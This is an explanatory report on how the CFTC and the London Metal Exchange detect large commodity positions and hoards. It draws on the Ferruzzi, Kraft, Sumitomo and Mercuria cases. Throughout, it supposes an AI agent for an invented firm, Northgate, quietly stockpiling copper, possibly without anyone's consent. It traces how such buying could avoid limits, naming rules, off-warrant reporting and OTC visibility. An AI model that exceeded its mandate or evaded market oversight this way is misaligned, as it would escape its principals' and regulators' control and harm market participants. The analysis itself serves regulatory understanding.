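A position limit is the largest position one holder may have in a contract without an exemption, and it is tightest in the spot month, when delivery is near. The current federal limits cover 25 physical commodities. Neeley (2020) reported in *CFTC Finalizes New Limits* that they doubled the spot-month maximum for corn, wheat and soybeans from 600 contracts to 1,200. The crude oil limit falls from 6,000 contracts three business days before the last trading day to 4,000 on the day before it, according to FindLaw's *Speculative Position Limit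 Levels*.

| Commodity | Reporting level | Spot-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 150 contracts (about 20,400 tonnes) | 1,200 contracts (about 163,000 tonnes) |
| Copper | 100 contracts (about 1,130 tonnes) | 1,000 contracts (about 11,300 tonnes) |
| Crude oil | 350 contracts (350,000 barrels) | 6,000 contracts, falling to 4,000 (6 million barrels, falling to 4 million) |

The gap between the columns means the CFTC can see a position well before it reaches the limit. A copper buyer, for example, becomes visible at a tenth of the limit.

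Suppose Northgate's agent has 1,300 December contracts by late November. Copper has no federal limit outside the spot month, but Comex has an accountability threshold, a position size above which the exchange may demand an explanation or a reduction. Once the spot month begins, Northgate can hold no more than 1,000 contracts unless it has an exemption. Exemptions are mainly for hedgers, whose futures reduce a price risk in their ordinary business. A cable maker with orders to fill could probably get one, but a company that only wants to stockpile copper would have a much weaker case.

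So the agent sells 300 contracts and takes delivery on the other 1,000. It now owns about 11,300 tonnes of copper and has broken no rule. The limit restricts how many contracts the company can hold at one time, not how much copper it can own, so the company could take delivery again later. Three delivery months would be enough for the full 25,000 tonnes, and the CFTC would have had the company's name throughout.

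### What the analyst asks

Each morning, CFTC staff compare the largest positions with prices and with the supply of the commodity. The most important question on the CFTC's published list is still whether the largest buyer's position exceeds the deliverable supply that the buyer does not already own. This test works well for detecting a corner but poorly for detecting a hoard. When the CFTC was setting the present limits, estimates put the deliverable supply of Comex copper at about 11,600 contracts. If that figure still held, Northgate could hold 1,000 contracts in the spot month and pass the test until it owned about 10,600 contracts' worth of copper, or 91% of the deliverable supply. Taking the metal out of the warehouses would cause problems for Northgate sooner, because the deliverable supply would shrink while its position stayed the same.

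To apply the test, staff also need to know what the buyer already owns. The daily data include delivery notices, so staff can see that a large trader took copper through the exchange. The data do not show whether the trader later sold the copper or what else it bought from merchants.

Other questions on the list are better suited to detecting a patient buyer. Staff ask whether taking delivery is the cheapest way to get the commodity. If it is, Northgate has an ordinary reason to take delivery, but its use of the exchange looks odd if a merchant would sell it the same copper for less. Staff also ask whether the price gap between the expiring contract and the next one reflects real supply and demand, and whether delivering on the exchange is more profitable than selling in the cash market.

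The CFTC calls the difference between the cash and futures prices an excellent barometer of trouble. When the expiring future is abnormally expensive compared with the cash price, or both are abnormally high compared with similar cash prices elsewhere, staff have reason to examine the motives of traders with large bought positions. If a hoarder buys slowly enough not to move these prices, the analyst has little evidence except the size of its position and its habit of taking delivery. That might well be enough for staff to phone the trader, but probably not to order it to stop.

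Outsiders could not do the analyst's work, because the law generally forbids the CFTC from publishing a named trader's position. The public gets the Commitments of Traders report, which groups large traders by category. *CFTC to publish commitment of traders report bi-weekly after agricultural market feedback* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported in October that the publication lag would fall from three days to two. Rival traders will learn sooner that somebody is buying, but the report still won't identify the buyer.

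### Ferruzzi's soybeans, 1989

In 1989, the Italian group Ferruzzi built up a very large position in soybean futures on the Chicago Board of Trade. Ferruzzi owned Central Soya, an American soybean processor, so it had a real use for the beans and was exempt, as a hedger, from the limit on speculative positions. It was already a dominant buyer in the May contract. Exchange and CFTC staff knew from the daily reports that the position was Ferruzzi's, and that spring they pressed the company to reduce it.

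Ferruzzi then held a still larger position in the July contract. By early July it had bought more than 20 million bushels, against a speculative limit of 3 million, and it owned much of the soybean stock in the approved warehouses. The sellers would have had great difficulty finding enough soybeans that Ferruzzi did not already own, which is the situation described in the CFTC's main question.

In early July the CFTC withdrew Ferruzzi's hedging exemption. On 11 July the exchange ordered every trader with more than 3 million bushels of July soybean contracts to cut their position by at least 20% a day. Nobody could hold more than 3 million bushels by 18 July or more than 1 million by the 20th, when the contract expired. The price fell, and farmers with soybeans to sell sued the exchange. Traders sued Ferruzzi in *In Re Soybean Futures Litigation*, where the federal court in Chicago set out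 the four-part manipulation test. Ferruzzi denied manipulating the market.

Reporting worked here. The authorities already knew who the holder was, and they acted before the contract expired. But about two months passed between the staff's concern over the May contract and the first compulsory measure, and the company argued throughout that it needed the beans. The order also covered only futures, so Ferruzzi kept the soybeans it already owned, which are what a hoarder would want.

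### Kraft's wheat, 2011

Kraft, the American food company, used wheat at a flour mill in Toledo, Ohio, where local wheat was expensive in the second half of 2011. According to the CFTC's later complaint, Kraft bought 3,150 December wheat contracts in early December, covering 15.75 million bushels, or about six months' supply for the mill. The position was 21 times the reporting level and more than five times the speculative limit, which was then 600 contracts.

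The CFTC alleged that Kraft never meant to use all that wheat. The purchase was supposed to convince the market that Kraft would take delivery through the exchange and stop buying locally, so that local sellers would lower their prices and the December contract would rise compared with later ones. The agency said the plan worked, and that Kraft gained more than $5.4 million from cheaper wheat and from its futures. The companies involved fought the case for years before settling for $16 million.

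Kraft allegedly pretended to want wheat that it did not want, which is nearly the reverse of what a hoarder does. Its case is less reassuring about surveillance than Ferruzzi's. Brokers had to report the position the morning after it passed 150 contracts, yet Kraft was finished with it before any authority took compulsory action. A miller with a large wheat position is not obviously suspicious, and the CFTC needed evidence of Kraft's plans to argue that this one was.

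| | Buying began | First warning to an authority | First compulsory measure | End of the holder's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferruzzi | By spring 1989 | Daily reports; staff pressed the company by May 1989 | Early July 1989, with the exchange's order on 11 July | By 20 July 1989, for the futures only |
| Kraft | Early December 2011 | Early December 2011, inferred from the reporting rule | None while it held the position; complaint on 1 April 2015 | Mid-December 2011, when the contract expired |

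An AI agent working for a real manufacturer would look more like Kraft than Ferruzzi. It would have a known owner and a plausible need, and only the amount would be in doubt. A regulator could resolve that doubt only by finding out how much of the commodity the factory used and how much it already had in storage.

### Goods that no position report covers

If Northgate bought its 25,000 tonnes from merchants and never opened a futures account, it would not appear in any of these reports, because large trader reporting starts with a position at a broker. Even a company that took delivery on futures would drop out of the reports afterwards, because they cover its contracts but not the copper it received. The CFTC's published questions mostly concern the contract that is about to expire, and none covers how much one holder has taken away over two years.

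Form 204 was for a long time the one partial exception. Hedgers that exceeded the federal limits in grains and soybean products had to file this monthly statement of their cash market position, which covered the goods they owned and their fixed-price agreements to buy and sell. CFTC staff compared these figures with the trader's futures, so a company claiming to hedge a million bushels had to report a matching cash position.

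The rule that raised the grain limits also ended Form 204. The CFTC approved the rule in October 2020, and it took effect in March 2021. The agency reasoned that exchanges already collected similar information from companies applying for exemptions, and that it could demand more through a special call. An applicant now describes its cash-market business to the exchange and renews the request at least once a year. The exchange passes information about exemptions to the CFTC. Cotton merchants still report some of their cash contracts every week. The CFTC's web page on large trader reporting still describes Form 204 as a requirement.

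For much of the grain trade, the change replaced a monthly count with an annual explanation, so a stockpile could grow a good deal between renewals. But the old form would not have revealed most hoards either. It never covered copper, and it applied only to hedgers whose futures exceeded the limit, so a company with a million tonnes of wheat and no futures did not have to file.

### Changes to the reports since 2024

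The CFTC's *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024) replaced the format of brokers' files, which had limited each record to 80 characters, a convention from the programming language Cobol. The new format can describe more complicated contracts and should reduce errors. The original deadline was 3 June 2026 (RegAlert, 2024), but the CFTC later postponed it. The change will help staff read the reports but does not add physical stocks to them.

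The agency's regulatory agenda, published in July 2026, includes further amendments to large trader reporting, according to the law firm Dechert. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reported that in November the agency also approved new reporting rules for certain event contracts, which pay out depending on whether something happens.

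A bigger change came in 2011, when Part 20 of the CFTC's rules began requiring clearing organisations, their members and swap dealers to report large positions in swaps linked to physical commodities. Firms had to convert each position into futures equivalents. A swap on 2,500 tonnes of copper, for example, would count as about 220 Comex contracts. The CFTC could then add that figure to the trader's futures position to see the combined total.

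The CFTC ended these routine reports on 17 July 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* (2026). Selig called such requirements "costly and duplicative" in the agency's announcement, excerpted in Metals Mine's *CFTC Sunsets Routine Large Trader Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps*. The reports duplicated information in swap data repositories, central databases that collect the details of individual swaps. The agency also said it made "limited use" of the Part 20 reports, according to FTF News.

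Part 20 was meant to be temporary. Under eCFR's *Sunset provision*, it would lapse once the CFTC found that the repositories were processing position data well enough for effective surveillance. The industry had argued for years that the repositories met this standard. FIA's *Petition for Repeal of a Rule (17 C.F.R. § 13.1)* (2025), from the main futures trade association, said that repository data identified the parties, product, amount and price, and arrived one day after a trade, compared with two days for Part 20 reports.

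In June 2024, the CFTC wrote in *Agency Information Collection Activities under OMB Review* that it had made no such finding and that large trader reporting was critical to its mission. It added that the repositories did not report in futures equivalents and that their descriptions of commodity products were not fully standardised. Both problems make it harder to add up one trader's position, and the case for the 2026 order depends on whether the agency has since solved them.

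The other argument was cost. *Sunset of Large Trader Reporting (LTR) for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026), a letter from the trade associations ISDA, FIA and SIFMA, put the annual cost at well over $1 million for some firms and tens of millions of dollars across the industry. The CFTC's 2024 estimate for equipment and running costs was similar, at about $34 million a year. The two sides disagreed much more about staff time. The CFTC assumed an average of 14 hours a year for each of 3,654 respondents, whereas FIA said hundreds of hours.

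The associations also complained that Part 20 covered many more swaps than the position limits do. The limits count only swaps with terms essentially identical to those of a futures contract, while Part 20 covered any swap linked to the price of a listed contract. The objection is fair if the only purpose is to enforce limits, but the wider coverage was an advantage for anyone looking for a trader with an unusually large interest in copper.

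Record-keeping duties and special calls remain, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC ends large trader reporting for commodity swaps* (2026). The repositories also remain, although their rules may change. RegAlert (2026) lists a document on swap data reporting that was open for public comment in June. The loss of Part 20 probably matters less for detecting a physical hoard than one would expect from the argument over it. Most commodity swaps settle in cash, so a buyer with 25,000 tonnes of copper swaps would have a large bet on the copper price but would not receive any copper.

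### Fewer people to read them

The daily reports are useful only if somebody follows them up, and the CFTC's staff shrank by 21.5% in a year, from about 708 full-time-equivalent employees at the end of fiscal year 2024 to about 556, according to the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The inspector general warned that the agency was losing staff while preparing to take on more responsibility for digital assets. The figures cover the whole agency and do not show how many surveillance analysts left.

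In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office to investigate. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), said that the agency's staff had fallen 25% since January 2025 and that it had reportedly offered more buyouts in June. The letter also said that enforcement actions had fallen from 58 in the 2024 fiscal year to 11 in the first 12 months of the new administration. Enforcement counts are a weak measure of surveillance, since priorities changed along with the staff. But even when it had more staff, the agency took more than three years to bring the Kraft case to court.

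The CFTC's leadership has emphasised better technology. Selig (2026), in *Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig*, told a House committee in April that he was working to reinvigorate the enforcement division and upgrade surveillance tools, and by October he was describing AI that the agency was building to police markets. His prepared testimony did not claim that automation makes up for the lost staff, though automation plausibly could for some of the work. Software can compare every broker's file with the exchange's totals each morning and rank positions against deliverable supply. People are still needed to telephone Northgate, judge whether its explanation makes sense and decide whether to demand its warehouse records.

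Whistleblowers can also tell the CFTC about activity that position reports leave out. The CFTC has awarded them about $390 million since 2014, in cases that produced nearly $3.2 billion in penalties. Separate funding for the whistleblower programme's running costs expired in September 2025, so one fund now pays for both awards and running costs. The CFTC Office of Inspector General warned that the programme would stop if awards emptied that fund. An employee who knew about Northgate's plan could report it even if the company had never bought a futures contract. If an AI agent were buying without anyone's consent, there might be no such employee, and a broker, merchant or warehouse manager might be the first to notice.

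## Exchange warehouses and rules on dominant holders

The CFTC's daily reports cover contracts but not metal. The London Metal Exchange (LME) learns each morning what contracts its members' clients hold and who controls the metal in its warehouses. It can make a dominant holder lend to traders who are short. The LME no longer knows who owns the metal once it leaves the warrant system.

### What the exchange learns each morning

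Trading on the LME runs through member firms, and most other traders are clients of a member. The LME requires members to report every net position, whatever its size, by 08:30 on the next business day. This covers both their own positions and each client's. Northgate Storage, the invented company whose AI agent wants 25,000 tonnes of copper, became reportable in the United States at 100 contracts, or about 1,130 tonnes. On the LME, its first 25-tonne lot should be reported under its name by the next business morning.

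Warrants have a separate daily deadline of 17:00, by which members must assign every warrant under their control to an account in LMEsword, the exchange's electronic warrant system. The account must identify the "Effective Controller", the party with the ownership interest in the metal, by a code linked to a legal entity identifier or a named individual. If Northgate pledges its warrants to a bank as security for a loan, the bank holds them, but they still count as Northgate's.

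The exchange then adds up the holdings of each company and its affiliates across all their brokers, which no single broker could do. When the LME consulted on its new rules, several respondents pointed out that members cannot see what a client holds elsewhere. The exchange replied that it would hold members responsible only for what they could know (LME's *Introducing Regulatory Position Limits, Exemptions and position management controls* (2026)).

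The LME may also treat unconnected traders as one if it believes they have a common purpose. The policy does not define "common purpose" precisely enough to show whether the term would cover separately owned AI agents that had the same aim but no shared plan.

All this depends on members entering the right codes. The warrant system does not check codes as members enter them. As a general rule, the exchange may act against a member after errors or late files on five or more business days in a month. A wrongly labelled warrant could therefore go uncorrected for a while.

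### The dominance formula

For positions close to delivery, the LME measures dominance with a formula:

(warrants + tomorrow position + cash position) ÷ live warrants

The tomorrow position is the holder's net contracts for delivery on the next business day, and the cash position is the net contracts for the business day after that. Everything is in lots. In the exchange's own example, a holder has 123 warrants, a tomorrow position of 456 lots and a cash position of 789 lots, and there are 1,500 live warrants:

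(123 + 456 + 789) ÷ 1,500 = 91.2%

This holder owns only about 8% of the metal on live warrant but has contracts to receive most of the rest within two days. A trader with 1,368 warrants and no contracts would get the same score. The formula can therefore detect a stock of metal that would not appear in a report of futures positions.

A holder whose score reaches 50% must offer to lend metal, at a price that the exchange caps:

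| Score | The holder must offer to lend until its score is | Highest premium for one day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Below 90% | None |
| 80% or more | Below 80% | 0.25% of the cash price |
| 50% or more | Below 50% | 0.5% of the cash price |

In the example, the holder must offer lots starting with the top band of its holding: 19 lots at no premium, then 150 at up to 0.25% and another 450 at up to 0.5%, for a total of 619. With copper at $10,000 a tonne, the two caps are $25 and $50 a tonne.

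To lend on the LME, a trader sells metal for delivery tomorrow and buys the same amount back for the day after. A short seller whose delivery is due can therefore borrow copper for a day at a tolerable price, and the holder is due to get it back. This removes most of the profit from a squeeze but does little to reduce a hoard. The LME acknowledges in its policy that a holder can obey the lending rule every day and still be dominant the next morning. The holder may also decline bids below the capped premium, so in a calm market it might lend very little.

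Northgate might not reach 50%. *LME's new position rules reflect a changed metals landscape* (Home, 2025) reports that the copper available in LME warehouses fell to a two-year low of 54,525 tonnes, or 2,181 lots, in June 2025. All 1,000 of Northgate's lots would have been 46% of that stock. The exchange would have known the company's name and exactly how much it held, but the lending rule would not have required Northgate to do anything.

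The score also rises when other holders remove their metal. If live warrants fell to 2,000 lots, Northgate would become dominant without buying anything. The exchange limits this effect with a floor, which is 1,220 lots for copper. When live warrants drop below the floor, the formula uses the floor instead, so that a modest holding in a nearly empty warehouse does not count as a threat. At the floor, Northgate would score 82%.

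### The front month

The first lending rule covers only the next two business days, but much of the LME's trade is in monthly contracts that expire on the third Wednesday. In June 2025 the exchange temporarily extended lending duties to the nearest monthly contract, and the LME's *Decision Notice on Amendment to Lending Rules* (2026) made the change permanent from 17 March 2026.

The front-month rule divides a trader's contracts up to the next monthly date by the "total available stock", which is all the metal in the LME system, including metal on cancelled warrants, that the trader does not already control. For the trader in the earlier corner example, the ratio would be 120 ÷ 40, or 300%, ignoring the minimum stock figures that also apply here.

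This rule turns the CFTC's main question about large longs into an automatic trigger. At 50%, the trader must be prepared to lend at a premium of no more than 3% of the previous closing price. Lending means selling the nearest month and buying the following one, which delays the trader's claim on the metal by a month. The cap on the premium falls to 1.5% at 80% and to zero at 90%. A trader above 150% may not add to the position.

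This rule protects people who have promised to deliver metal. A hoarder that already has its metal and holds no futures scores zero, however large its stock, because no one owes it delivery.

Andy Home, the Reuters columnist who reported the copper figures, noted that critics have long said the lending rules favour shorts over longs. He added that limiting high prices for prompt delivery may also weaken the incentive to bring metal to the exchange's warehouses. The LME accepts part of this argument. It introduced the floor in the two-day formula partly so that prices could rise in a real shortage and attract metal.

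Judging by how the rules work, capping what the holder can charge also makes it harder for outside observers to spot a high premium alongside full warehouses, the pattern that indicates a corner. The cap doesn't hide the premium entirely. In the same month, when one trader held positions equal to 80–90% of the available copper, the premium for one day's earlier delivery still reached $69 a tonne.

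### Limits since July 2026

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, used to set position limits for LME metals. On 6 July 2026 the exchange took over the job. The LME's *Policy Relating to Regulatory Position Limits and Exemptions* covers six metals, of which these are the three largest by tonnage allowed:

| Metal | Accountability threshold, spot month | Limit, spot month | Limit, other months |
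|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 15,000 lots (375,000 tonnes) | 30,000 lots (750,000 tonnes) | 45,000 lots (1,125,000 tonnes) |
| Copper | 9,000 lots (225,000 tonnes) | 18,000 lots (450,000 tonnes) | 25,000 lots (625,000 tonnes) |
| Zinc | 5,000 lots (125,000 tonnes) | 10,000 lots (250,000 tonnes) | 13,000 lots (325,000 tonnes) |

The spot month runs up to the next monthly date. Each accountability threshold is half the matching limit, and a trader who crosses it can expect the exchange to ask what the position is for. The exchange can then refuse to let the position grow or order the trader to reduce it. It also applies the thresholds to private contracts in the same metal, using weekly reports that members file.

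The new limits are tighter than the old ones for later months in all six metals. In the spot month, they rose for copper, lead and zinc and fell for aluminium, nickel and tin. The LME said that the FCA had set the old limits in 2017, when stocks were relatively high, and that a review of the 2022 nickel crisis had shown the need for stricter ones.

They are still much looser than American limits. A copper trader can hold about 40 times as much metal in the LME's spot month as in Comex's. Northgate's 1,000 lots would be a ninth of the level at which the LME starts asking questions, but the same tonnage would be well over Comex's limit. The LME will probably learn of a small buyer sooner, because it has no minimum reporting size, but it has less reason to act on what it sees.

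The limits cover futures, options and similar contracts. Like the American limits, they do not cap how much metal a trader may own.

A company that needs a bigger position can apply for a hedging exemption, which lasts up to a year. It must show that the contracts reduce risks in its real business and that it could unwind them in an orderly way. The LME may ask for trade data, accounts and internal policies. An AI agent could prepare the paperwork, but a suitably senior person at the company has to attest that the application is accurate. From January 2027, a company that is not a member must also sign a contract that puts it directly under the exchange's rules.

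### Sumitomo's copper

These rules have to deal with schemes like Yasuo Hamanaka's, the largest known attempt to take over the LME's warehouses. Hamanaka joined Sumitomo in 1970 and became head of its copper team in August 1987. The team was losing money on physical copper and had lost more on futures speculation meant to recover the losses. Hamanaka kept the speculative trades out of the company's accounts and recorded them in personal notebooks, according to the CFTC's 1998 order.

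From late 1993 he signed a series of supply contracts with a newly formed copper merchant in New York. By December 1994 they covered 1,194,000 tonnes for delivery from 1994 to 1997, mostly at 30,000 tonnes a month. Sumitomo had to pay the market price or an agreed minimum, whichever was higher. If the price rose above the minimum, the merchant owed Sumitomo 30% of that rise on the futures that hedged the contracts. With a minimum of $2,000 a tonne and a market price of $2,800, Sumitomo would receive $240 a tonne, or $7.2 million on a month's copper. Both firms therefore gained when the price rose.

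The contracts also gave Hamanaka an excuse to buy. He and the merchant pointed to them in 1995 and 1996 as proof that Sumitomo needed copper for its customers. In fact, Sumitomo immediately resold half the copper due in those two years to the merchant's own supplier, without ever taking delivery of it.

Hamanaka let the merchant trade in Sumitomo's name and on its credit through special "B" accounts at several brokers. He forged his superiors' signatures on the documents that authorised this. The two sides spoke daily about how to raise the price.

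In the autumn of 1995, Hamanaka authorised the purchase of all the copper in LME warehouses. The buying accelerated in late October. By 24 November, Sumitomo owned 93% of the stock through one brokerage house alone, and at times that quarter Sumitomo and the merchant controlled up to 100%. The price for immediate delivery rose to more than $300 above the three-month price. The difference drew copper from Comex warehouses in Arizona to the LME's warehouse in Long Beach, California. Sumitomo then lent and sold copper at the inflated prices.

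Other traders noticed that stocks were high even though buyers were paying extra for prompt delivery. According to The Northern Miner's *Collapse of copper price wreaks havoc on LME*, Hamanaka said Sumitomo needed the copper in case its supplies were interrupted, but other traders thought he was hoarding it to raise the price. A patient AI agent could give the same explanation and might be telling the truth.

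The authorities had heard about him years earlier. In 1991 an American copper trader wrote to the LME that Hamanaka had asked him to confirm a series of fake trades. The exchange approached Sumitomo, which investigated and found nothing. About a year later another trader took a similar story to the Securities and Futures Authority, a British regulator.

The CFTC stepped up its surveillance of copper in 1995. On 14 June 1996, the CFTC (1996) disclosed that it had been investigating the market and Sumitomo's trading for more than seven months. The investigation must have begun by mid-November 1995, within weeks of the rush to buy warehouse stock, but Sumitomo remained dominant until spring 1996.

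Sumitomo itself ended the scheme. It reassigned Hamanaka on 8 May 1996, and its hold on the market began to weaken. The company said an offshore bank had alerted it to trading vouchers that did not match its own books. It traced the discrepancy to Hamanaka, who confessed on 5 June. A week later the LME's chairman, Raj Bagri, told a press conference, "We don't believe manipulation has taken place." On 13 June, Sumitomo informed the CFTC of large unreported losses. Copper fell from highs of around $2,800 a tonne to below $2,000.

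Sumitomo eventually reported losses of $2.6 billion, and a Japanese court sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison. The company's 1998 settlement with the CFTC cost it another $150 million, made up of a $125 million penalty and $25 million set aside first for compensating victims. Sumitomo maintained that its managers had known nothing, and the CFTC made no finding on that point.

If the company was right, the case resembles an AI agent exceeding its instructions on a genuine account. Every outside record would have correctly named Sumitomo, but the people the LME contacted there about the 1991 warning would not have known what their trader was doing.

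### Which present rule would have caught Sumitomo

The two-day lending rule would have applied to Sumitomo by late November 1995. Its warrants would have put it in the top band on Friday 24 November, even without counting its contracts. The exchange would have had the figures by 08:30 on Monday 27 November, and Sumitomo would have had to start offering copper at no premium when the stock figures came out at 09:00. Sumitomo would have crossed the 50% threshold earlier, some time after the buying accelerated in late October.

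The front-month rule might well have worked even sooner. Sumitomo got much of its stock by standing for delivery on futures, so it must have held large positions in contracts that were about to expire. As its share of the warehouse stock grew, less metal was left for everyone else, and a given futures position would have produced a steadily higher ratio. The order does not give the size of those positions in lots, so an exact date can't be calculated.

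Position limits are a less certain safeguard. The Northern Miner repeated reports that Hamanaka had bought between 500,000 and a million tonnes, which is above today's spot-month limit of 450,000. But he spread his buying over many months, and he could have cited the supply contracts to apply for a hedging exemption. A reviewer would have seen a famous metals house with more than a million tonnes on order. A careful one who asked for delivery records might also have discovered that half the copper never arrived.

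The lending rules largely avoid this problem, because a commercial need for the metal does not excuse a client from lending. The front-month rule lets members apply to leave out futures that offset their private contracts, but a client trading through brokers, as Sumitomo did, cannot apply. Under these rules, the LME would not have had to decide whether Sumitomo needed the copper. Hamanaka also could not have blocked a lending order by ignoring it, because the exchange can tell a client's brokers to carry out the lending if the client fails to respond.

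These rules respond to large holdings near a delivery date, so none of them would have exposed the losses of the late 1980s or the fake trades of 1991. *Manipulation of Metals Futures*, a 1996 discussion paper on the affair, dates Sumitomo's manipulation to at least 1991 and argues that compulsory reports of client positions to exchanges would have been a better deterrent than prosecution. The LME now receives those reports. If it had had them in 1991, it could have compared the trades in that year's letter with Sumitomo's real positions instead of relying on the company's word.

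### Mercuria's aluminium

In 2025 the LME faced a comparable concentration of metal and acted while the holder still had it. Mercuria, a Swiss-based energy trading house expanding into metals, built up a huge aluminium position in the first half of the year, as Hunter, Farchy and Cang recount in *Mercuria trader who built huge LME aluminum bets has left*. Much of the aluminium in LME warehouses was Russian, and Mercuria was betting that any easing of sanctions would raise its value.

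By June Mercuria's position in that month's contract had exceeded 862,000 tonnes. The warehouses held only about 320,000 tonnes on live warrant, and Mercuria already owned more than 90% of that, which left other traders with at most 32,000 tonnes. If Mercuria had held its contracts to expiry, the sellers could have struggled to find enough aluminium to deliver.

The LME's lending rule at the time did not cover the monthly contract, and Mercuria had not broken any rule. The exchange instead used its general power to prevent "undesirable" situations and compelled Mercuria to lend its June position at no premium, as *LME acts to shield aluminum market from huge Mercuria bet* describes. The metals firm DJJ dates this arrangement to early June. On 20 June the exchange turned it into a general rule for all traders, which it later made permanent.

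The new limits would also have applied to a position of 862,000 tonnes, which is about 34,500 lots and well over today's spot-month limit of 30,000. The position was so much larger than the stock held by others that the 150% rule would have stopped it from growing long before it reached that size.

The June contract traded at or below the July price, with no sign of a squeeze. But the order applied only to contracts, and Mercuria kept its metal. On 2 September it held more than 421,000 tonnes, still over 90% of the warrants, according to AlCircle's *UK regulator seeks clarity on Mercuria's sway over LME aluminium stocks*. People familiar with the matter said the holding was distorting prices for prompt delivery.

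By then the FCA wanted to know why Mercuria was holding so much aluminium, what it meant to do with it and when it might release it. A regulator would need to ask a hoarder the same questions. They came about four months after Mercuria's share of the warrants had passed 90%, and the company did not have to sell anything as a result.

Mercuria gave up its dominant position in the second half of September, after hopes of a peace deal in Ukraine had faded. *Mercuria pares vast aluminum bet that's roiled market for months* (Farchy and Burton, 2025) reported that the company released much of the Russian metal and kept mostly non-Russian aluminium. Mercuria was also behind the cancellation of warrants for about 100,000 tonnes in Port Klang, Malaysia, to supply customers. That tonnage is four times Northgate's planned hoard.

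| | Buying began | First warning to an authority | First compulsory measure | End of the holder's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo | Supply contracts from late 1993; rapid buying of warehouse stock from late October 1995 | 1991, in a trader's letter to the LME | None in the CFTC's account while Hamanaka ran the position; CFTC order in May 1998 | From May 1996 |
| Mercuria | First half of 2025 | By May 2025, inferred from the daily reports | Early June 2025, when the LME compelled it to lend | Second half of September 2025, for its dominance only |

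Mercuria was an easy case in some ways, because it was a well-known company that talked publicly about its reasons and its position was too large to overlook. The LME publishes large holdings in percentage bands without naming the holders, so rivals could see that one trader owned most of the aluminium, and journalists soon learned who it was. A buyer the size of Northgate would attract much less attention.

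### When the exchange does not get a name

The LME's policy notes that the warrant system "does not purport to create a register of beneficial owners". The system records who controls the metal, which is enough to apply the lending rules. If the controller is a company, the record leads only to its legal entity identifier, which does not reveal the people behind the company.

Contracts can be harder to trace than warrants, because a member's client may be a broker with its own clients. Members must identify each client in the chain until they reach the end client. Local secrecy laws sometimes forbid this, so a member that has tried and failed to get a name may give the exchange a reasoned explanation instead. It must still report as far down the chain as the law allows. If only a confidentiality clause prevents disclosure, the LME expects the member to get consent or find a way to override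 the clause.

Respondents to the LME's consultation objected strongly to these demands, arguing that members often had no legal means to get the names and that an 08:30 deadline would produce late and unreliable data. But the FCA had already warned that if exchanges cannot identify the ultimate holders, they cannot tell "where large positions and risks are building".

Some clients did not want to reveal their own customers to a member that might compete for the business. LME's *Commodity Position Reports and End Client Reporting* (2026) announced in July that the exchange would not prioritise enforcement against a member that had made every effort to get the customers' names and failed only because of this concern. The member also does not have to drop the client. The LME plans a channel through which clients could send the names directly to the exchange, and it expects the concession to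 last until that channel exists.

The concession applies only to the LME's own rule and leaves the FCA's reporting requirements unchanged. The exchange can still demand the end client's name whenever it is concerned about a position, and it will not grant an exemption for hedging on behalf of an anonymous customer.

For detecting a slow accumulation, though, the LME's power to ask who owns a position is less useful than daily reports that name the owner. The exchange needs a reason for concern before it asks, and a small position within a broker's total gives it little. The lots still appear in the data, but the LME may be unable to add them to the same owner's other holdings. This could happen with an AI agent that trades through a chain of brokers for ordinary commercial reasons, even if no one tried to conceal its holdings.

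### Metal off warrant

The dominance formula counts live warrants. When an owner cancels a warrant, the metal drops out of that count, and once the metal leaves the exchange warehouse, it drops out of the LME's stock figures too. Companies that buy copper to use it do this routinely, and a hoarder that wanted to store metal in its own warehouse would do the same.

The LME would notice the metal leaving a warehouse, because it monitors warrant flows and changes in stock and publishes new stock figures every morning. Loading metal out also takes time, so a large stock cannot disappear overnight. But the LME would know only who controlled the metal when it left.

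Owners often keep metal in LME-registered warehouses without putting it on warrant, usually because the rent is lower. Since April 2025 the exchange has reported this off-warrant stock daily instead of monthly. Subscribers get each report the next morning and everyone else gets it after three days, according to LME's *Off warrant stock reporting*. A year's subscription cost $1,200 in 2026.

The reports give the tonnage of each metal in each location. In a sample published by the LME, the worldwide total for copper is 44,743 tonnes, including 16,391 in Rotterdam and 11,620 in Busan, South Korea. If Northgate moved its 25,000 tonnes off warrant and left it in Rotterdam, the city's figure would rise to 41,391 tonnes and the world total would rise by more than half. An analyst could spot such a jump within a day. If the copper arrived at 500 tonnes a week from several sellers, the increase would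 be much harder to distinguish from ordinary trade.

In either case the report would not name Northgate, because warehouses report how much metal they hold, not who owns it. The exchange makes some checks, such as asking how off-warrant stock relates to later deliveries onto warrant, but it does not verify the figures.

Several traders asked the LME to include this metal in the front-month formula. They argued that leaving it out gives holders a reason to take metal off warrant, which makes the market less transparent. The LME replied that it could not include it because it cannot reliably identify the beneficial owner of off-warrant stock. When discussing the two-day rule, it added that withdrawing metal solely to create or worsen a shortage would break its rules and market abuse law. This prohibition would not stop a hoarder that withdraws metal to keep it.

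The reports also cover only metal that the LME would accept for delivery and that is stored in a registered warehouse. They leave out copper in a factory yard, in a private store or on a ship.

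## Private contracts outside the exchanges

A trader can build a large position in a metal without placing any orders on an exchange by signing private contracts with banks or brokers. These contracts usually use prices taken from the exchange, and each bank or broker knows only about its own deals. In March 2022, such positions helped force the London Metal Exchange (LME) to suspend nickel trading. The LME has since collected weekly reports on private contracts, which would reveal many positions it could not see before.

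### One buyer and five banks

Suppose Northgate Storage, the invented company that wants 25,000 tonnes of copper, signs over-the-counter (OTC) contracts with five banks. Each contract covers 5,000 tonnes, or 200 LME lots. Each bank has a record of one customer buying 200 lots, which is not unusual in copper. Only Northgate's own books show the total of 1,000 lots.

The banks don't want to bet against Northgate on the copper price, so they buy futures on the exchange to offset what they have sold. If each buys 200 lots, the LME sees all 1,000, but under the names of five banks. The LME may also see fewer than 1,000. If another customer has sold one of the banks 150 lots of copper, that bank needs to buy only 50 lots on the exchange, and the other 150 lots of its contract with Northgate don't appear there.

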